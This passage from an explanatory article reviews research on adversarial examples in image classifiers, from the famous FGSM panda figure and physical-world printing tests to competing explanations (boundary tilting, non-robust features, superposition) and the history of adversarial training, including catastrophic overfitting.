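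They compared the fast method with two that take many small steps. The basic iterative method repeats the fast step, moving each pixel by one level at a time and never further than ε from its original value. The least-likely-class method does the same but moves the image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the share that Inception v3 classified correctly, with ε in levels out of 255.

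| Method | ε | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, direct from file | Altered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Fast | 8 | 70.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% |
| Fast | 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% |
| Fast | 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

At an ε of 16, the fast method lowered accuracy as much on photographs of printed images as on the digital files. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on the files and the weakest on the photographs, probably because it relies on fine adjustments that printing and photographing destroy. At an ε of 2, the fast method lowered accuracy on the photographs by only 11 percentage points, which is weak evidence because the test used only about a hundred images.

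A further test let the attacker choose which images to use. The group kept only those that the network had classified correctly before the change and misclassified afterwards with at least 80% confidence. With the fast method at an ε of 16, the network's accuracy on photographs of the altered images was 5.1%, compared with 81.8% for the unaltered versions. At an ε of 2 it was 49.5%, compared with 88.9%, so even very faint perturbations can survive printing if the attacker selects the images. The least-likely-class method at an ε of 2 had no effect on photographs.

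Kurakin and colleagues also tried several printouts on a phone app that ran a different network. The app recognised an unaltered photograph of a washing machine as a "washer" but misclassified the altered versions. They reported no error rates for this demonstration.

These results show that adversarial examples can exist outside a computer, but not that the panda example would survive printing. The smallest perturbation in the tests was about twice the size of the panda's, and nobody in the study printed the panda. The test conditions were also mild. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the angle and lighting as unconstrained, which overstates the variety. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) more accurately says that the printouts seem to work only right in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle.

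A later experiment showed how much an attacker gains by accounting for printing and photographing when creating the images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six ImageNet photographs, the same four values of ε and 113 photos from an iPhone 13 Pro. Its attacks computed the loss from the network's predictions on photographs of the printouts, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The same images worked poorly as attacks when fed directly to the network. Six photographs are a small sample, but the result supports Kurakin and colleagues' view that their success rates were a lower limit.

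### From the paper to the textbook example

In his 2015 KDnuggets post, Goodfellow reprinted the panda with the confidences rounded to 60% and 99%, and remarked that such mistakes had "captured the public imagination". He wrote the post to correct misconceptions, including the idea that a classifier could simply refuse to process suspicious inputs. He replied that a spammer would still benefit from making a filter reject messages.

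By February 2017, writers were using the panda to introduce AI safety. OpenAI's post opens with it and argues that adversarial examples are a concrete safety problem that researchers can make progress on in the short term. The post also describes how attackers could use stickers or paint to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for another sign. In the same month, *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a post on Adrian Colyer's research blog, used the panda to introduce attacks on systems such as driverless cars. It gives the classifier's confidence in the original image as 59.7% instead of 57.7%.

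In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, called the panda a "canonical example". They also returned to another claim in the KDnuggets post, that human brains do not make the same kind of mistake as networks. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Perturbations designed to fool ten networks at once influenced their choices. But at 32 levels or more, these perturbations were over thirty times as large as the panda's and easy to notice, so the study is not evidence that anyone could see the panda as a gibbon.

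The figure also spread to other fields and to teaching. *Convolutional neural networks* (2018), a review for radiologists, reprinted it. TensorFlow's tutorial calls it one of the most famous adversarial images, and the tutorial for PyTorch, another widely used library, takes its notation from "the famous FGSM panda example". Vidnerová and Neruda's slides for the Czech Academy of Sciences, *Adversarial examples* (2025), use it to introduce threats to the safety and reliability of machine learning. TDWI's explainer of May 2026 uses it to show what an attacker can do with full access to a model's weights.

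None of these works explains why the panda overtook the ostriches, which had appeared a year earlier and showed a stranger mistake. The layout probably helped. The ostrich pictures form a grid of photographs that all have the same wrong label, while the panda figure shows the whole method in one line, with the formula underneath and a confidence for each panel. It also shows that the network was more confident in the wrong label (99.3%) than in the correct one (57.7%). The method is also short enough for a beginner's tutorial, unlike the 2013 search. These explanations are inferences from the pictures and from where people used them. The ostrich example also remained in use, and Elsayed and colleagues open their abstract with a school bus labeled as an ostrich and leave the panda for the background section.

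The earlier paper was runner-up for the first Test of Time award from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which was given in 2024 and covered papers from the 2013 and 2014 meetings. The winner was *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling. ICLR credited the runner-up with helping to start research on attacks and defences. The panda paper was not eligible because it appeared at the 2015 meeting.

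### Who needs an invisible change?

The panda's fame helped focus attention on changes that nobody can see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues (2018) questioned whether any real attacker is limited to such changes.

They classified attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted attacker is given an image and must alter it so that no person could notice the change. Others only have to keep the content recognisable, avoid suspicion or deliver some payload, and some face no restriction on the input. They found realistic cases for every kind of attacker except the most restricted. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers will put up with that. A spammer can design an image from scratch. The stop sign, which OpenAI had used as an example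 the year before, doesn't fit the most restricted case either, since an attacker can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every network.

Gilmer and colleagues also objected to how changes to an image were measured. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, but a limit like ε excludes it because many pixel values change by a large amount. They tested the best available defence for MNIST, a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer's group altered only the background around the digits, with no limit on how much, the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to its weights.

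According to Gilmer and colleagues, the small perturbations in the 2014 paper were meant as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. They wrote that this had not happened so far. This is a strong objection to citing the panda as a security threat, at least without naming a system and an attacker, but it does not undermine the panda as evidence that a network and a person process the same photograph differently. They also accepted that there are good reasons unrelated to security for studying small perturbations.

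Goodfellow co-authored the paper but recorded a disagreement with his co-authors in it. They argued that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow argued that volume is usually irrelevant and that what matters is whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast method finds a single point near each image, and most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify that point even though it has no volume. In a footnote, he also defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might matter for security later.

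## How the explanation and the defence fared, 2015 to 2026

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that networks have adversarial examples mainly because they behave almost linearly, and that training networks on one-step examples makes them resist adversarial examples. Critics challenged the first claim within two years, and Goodfellow himself helped to find a serious fault in the second.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

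Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that an aligned perturbation changes a linear score in proportion to the number of inputs. But they pointed out that the score w·x grows at the same rate if weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the perturbation's relative effect stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Perturbations that fooled them on 99% of test digits had a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is roughly 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no harder to see in the large images, even though they had about fifty times as many pixels.

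The enlarged digits contain more pixels but hardly any more detail, so the test is weak evidence about photographs, whose extra pixels contain extra patterns. The objection also does not affect the comparison with noise, because an aligned change still has √n times the effect of a random one.

Their second argument used a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would make a person unsure too. Tanay and Griffin admit that the example is artificial, but it contradicts the 2014 paper's conclusion that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is sufficient to cause adversarial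 examples.

Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial examples arise from the position of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches labels. In a simplified picture, the images are spread over a sheet of paper, and the boundary is a second sheet cutting through it. If the sheets cross at a right angle, most images are far from the boundary. But the second sheet can tilt around the line where they cross until it almost lies on the first. The images keep their labels because that line hasn't moved, but the boundary is now just above or below every image.

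Tilting costs almost nothing in accuracy if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data, the share of images that change label when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂ is

(1/π) [arctan(s tan θ₂) − arctan(s tan θ₁)]

where s is the spread of the data in the direction of the tilt divided by their spread across the untilted boundary. With s = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of images. For an image lying on the sheet, the distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth of what it was.

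On the 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, the penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. With a strong penalty, the weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, and the perturbations were large and interpretable. With a weak one, the model overfitted and the perturbations became faint and noise-like, as in the panda figure. Tanay and Griffin therefore suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting. One of their own results fits this suggestion poorly. After a standard rescaling of the inputs, a linear classifier had a test error of 1.5%, slightly lower than without it, yet perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

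Transfer is also hard to reconcile with the overfitting hypothesis. If networks overfit different training images, their boundaries should tilt in different directions, but Szegedy's group had found in 2013 that enlarged perturbations carried over between networks with no training images in common. Tilting can still explain transfer if the low-variance directions contain real information about the classes, which both networks would then learn. It is also compatible with the linear account, since a tilted boundary can be flat. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

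### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image datasets are full of faint patterns that do carry such information. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to an average of zero. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

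E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Training still rewards a network for using it, because the only goal is to predict the correct labels.

In the main experiment, the group took each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed it slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to some target class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. The group then trained a new network on only these relabelled images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

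| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative, although its figures are the lowest. In that test, every dog image had the same wrong label, so a network that had learned from the features people see would consistently misclassify real dogs and score close to zero. Only patterns in the perturbations could have helped. Because those patterns helped on new images, they were not accidents of the training set, which is strong evidence against overfitting as the general cause.

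In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on that set in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial images. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as on the network's design, the cause given in the 2014 paper.

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer much as Goodfellow did. He had proposed that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights; they say that the networks learn similar non-robust features, because these are present in the data. They trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which had been made with a network called ResNet-50. The better a design learned from those images, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design. This account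 is compatible with the linear one, because the data determine which faint patterns receive weight, and a nearly linear response lets an attacker add up many small changes to them.

Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran's "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too" constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn a good classifier, so some adversarial examples exploit no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and pointed out that their theory predicts that such examples will not transfer. Gabriel Goh showed that a small part of the accuracy in the random-target experiment could come from robust features that leak into the perturbations. Leakage can't explain the fixed-target result, where robust features indicate the wrong class. Goh also found that the formal definition admits odd cases, such as a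 useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that the definition is looser than the intuition behind it, but replied that networks trained on such features would not have worked on new images.

It is less certain how invisible the patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these findings, describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would choose. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested.

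### Superposition

Newer explanations look inside the network. A layer with d units can store more than d features by giving each one its own direction, as long as few are active at once. This is superposition. In d dimensions at most d directions can all be at right angles, so some of the features must overlap. If feature i has direction vᵢ and activation aᵢ, and the layer's output is h, then reading off feature j gives

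vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference, which stays small on ordinary images. An attacker can increase it by slightly activating many overlapping features, each with the sign that pushes the reading in the desired direction. A hundred features, each with an overlap of 0.05 and an activation of 0.1, add 0.5 to the reading. The 2014 explanation sums small changes to pixels in the same way.

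In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on small linear networks in which they could control the overlap between features. Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient attack closely matched those calculated from the geometry, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. This is a better counterexample than Tanay and Griffin's black and white images, because whether the same kind of linear network was vulnerable depended only on the overlap.

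How often attacks transferred between networks also depended on how the networks arranged their features. With independent inputs, each training run arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With inputs correlated in pairs, 33% did. Correlations among all the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. The group trained vision transformers, a more recent design than GoogLeNet, on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the last layer before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for ten classes, overlap in it predicted how a perturbation would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, so overlap between the classes explained little of the attack. Heavy weight decay without narrowing the layer raised the correlation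 from 0.14 to 0.79, which suggests that a common remedy for overfitting can make features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They present their account as a refinement of the linear one, in which linearity makes gradient attacks possible and the overlaps determine which directions are dangerous.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy networks, increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real network, so they measured it indirectly, using the error of a second model trained to decompose a layer's output into separate features. Among ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet,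 this error was lower for the more robust ones, as expected if they contain less superposition. Many-step attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as clean images did. The fast gradient sign method activated only 1.02 times as many there, so this particular evidence hardly applies to the method used to make the panda example.

If Gorton and Lewis are right, making a network robust by removing superposition reduces the number of features it can store. Experiments on adversarial training had already found that robust networks need to be larger.

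### One-step training on ImageNet

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gave the ImageNet error rate missing from the panda paper. The fast method produced an error of 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 levels out of 255. Inception v3, the network tested, misclassified about 22% of unaltered photographs. Increasing ε sixteenfold made strikingly little difference. If the network's response were linear over that whole range, larger steps should have caused many more errors.

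They then trained the network with a one-step method that moves each image towards its least likely class. Half the images in each training batch were adversarial, with ε chosen at random, because a network trained at a single ε resisted only attacks at that ε. The table gives accuracy at an ε of 16 levels.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
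| Many steps, away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The first row shows that the defence nearly solved the problem of one-step attacks, while lowering accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point. The other two rows show that it gave essentially no protection against an attacker who takes several steps. It was still useful against attackers without access to the network, because one-step examples transferred best. Between two copies of Inception v3, 56% to 58% of one-step examples transferred, compared with 13% to 15% for the many-step least-likely-class method.

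One-step tests could also mislead because of an effect that Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. A network trained and tested with the fast method classified 88.7% of adversarial images correctly at an ε of 8, but only 76.6% of unaltered ones, so the attack was clearly not working. The fast method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which is so predictable that the network can learn to read the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues recommended using the network's own predicted label instead. When they checked the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014, they found at most 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test digits, so leaking does not account for the network's low error of 17.9%.

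### Why Mądry and colleagues took many small steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from what a defender actually wants, which is a low cost even under the worst allowed perturbation:

minimise over θ: E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

For small ε, the fast method often comes close to solving the inner maximisation. Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε, networks trained with it learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations one step can produce and had no resistance to stronger attacks.

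Their alternative was projected gradient descent, essentially the basic iterative method from the printing tests started from a random point within the limit. The loss has many peaks, so such a search might miss the highest. The group restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found many separate peaks of almost the same height. They conjectured that a network that resisted this attack would resist any other gradient-based attack. The restarts support this but cannot rule out a rare higher peak.

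On MNIST, with an ε of 0.3, the trained network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% of those altered by the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8 levels, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against the fast method and 45.8% against 20 steps. The same design had reached 95.2% with ordinary training, so the protection lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Small networks trained against the many-step attack assigned every image to one class. Kurakin's group had found no benefit from many-step training on ImageNet and had guessed that it might need much larger models.

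### Collapse and repair

Many-step training is slow because every step needs another pass through the network. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to the one-step method, but moved each pixel of the original image by a random amount within the limit before taking the step. They tested the trained networks with 50-step attacks from ten random starts. The first row repeats Mądry's 20-step result, and the other rows come from their own training runs.

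| Training | Data | ε | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Seven steps, faster training schedule | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 82.46% | 50.69% |
| One step from the original image | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of ε from a random start | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
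| One step of 2ε from a random start | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | ImageNet | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | ImageNet | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% |

The best one-step network took 12 minutes to train. Mądry's method took more than three days on the same hardware, or 69 minutes with the faster schedule. Wong and colleagues concluded that one-step training can be as effective as many-step training. This is true when compared with Mądry's original figure, but many-step training with the faster schedule was more than four points better.

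The two zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to many-step attacks during training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the network overfits to the weak attack, not to the training images. Wong and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too uniform. A step from the original image changes every pixel by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on changes in between. Stopping training before the collapse preserved some resistance, 38.86% for the plain method. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the random start was unreliable in longer runs. It proposes checking for a collapse every 20 batches and switching to many-step training until the network recovers.

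Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the collapse by saving a plain one-step network's weights every few batches. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while accuracy on clean images rose. Before the collapse, the one-step and ten-step attacks pushed images in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82, but afterwards the cosine was 0.00. The network had become so curved around each image that the gradient there no longer pointed towards the damaging perturbations. One-step training can thus destroy the near-linearity that made the one-step attack work.

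The collapse barely shows in the training loss. When Pan moved the weights gradually from their running average to their collapsed values, the loss varied by at most 7.5%, but the network's resistance fell by 69% to 77%. The running average stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan's repair resets the weights to that average whenever resistance drops on a held-out set of images. The repair works only with added terms that keep the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images close together. It fails in plain one-step training because the average eventually drifts too.

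With those terms, the repaired method had no collapses on CIFAR-10, where half the runs without the reset had failed. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks, it classified 50.45% of the test images correctly at an ε of 8/255. This is the best result for fast methods, and it was obtained on ResNet18, a fairly small network. Larger networks could score higher, since both Kurakin's and Mądry's groups found that they gain more from adversarial training.
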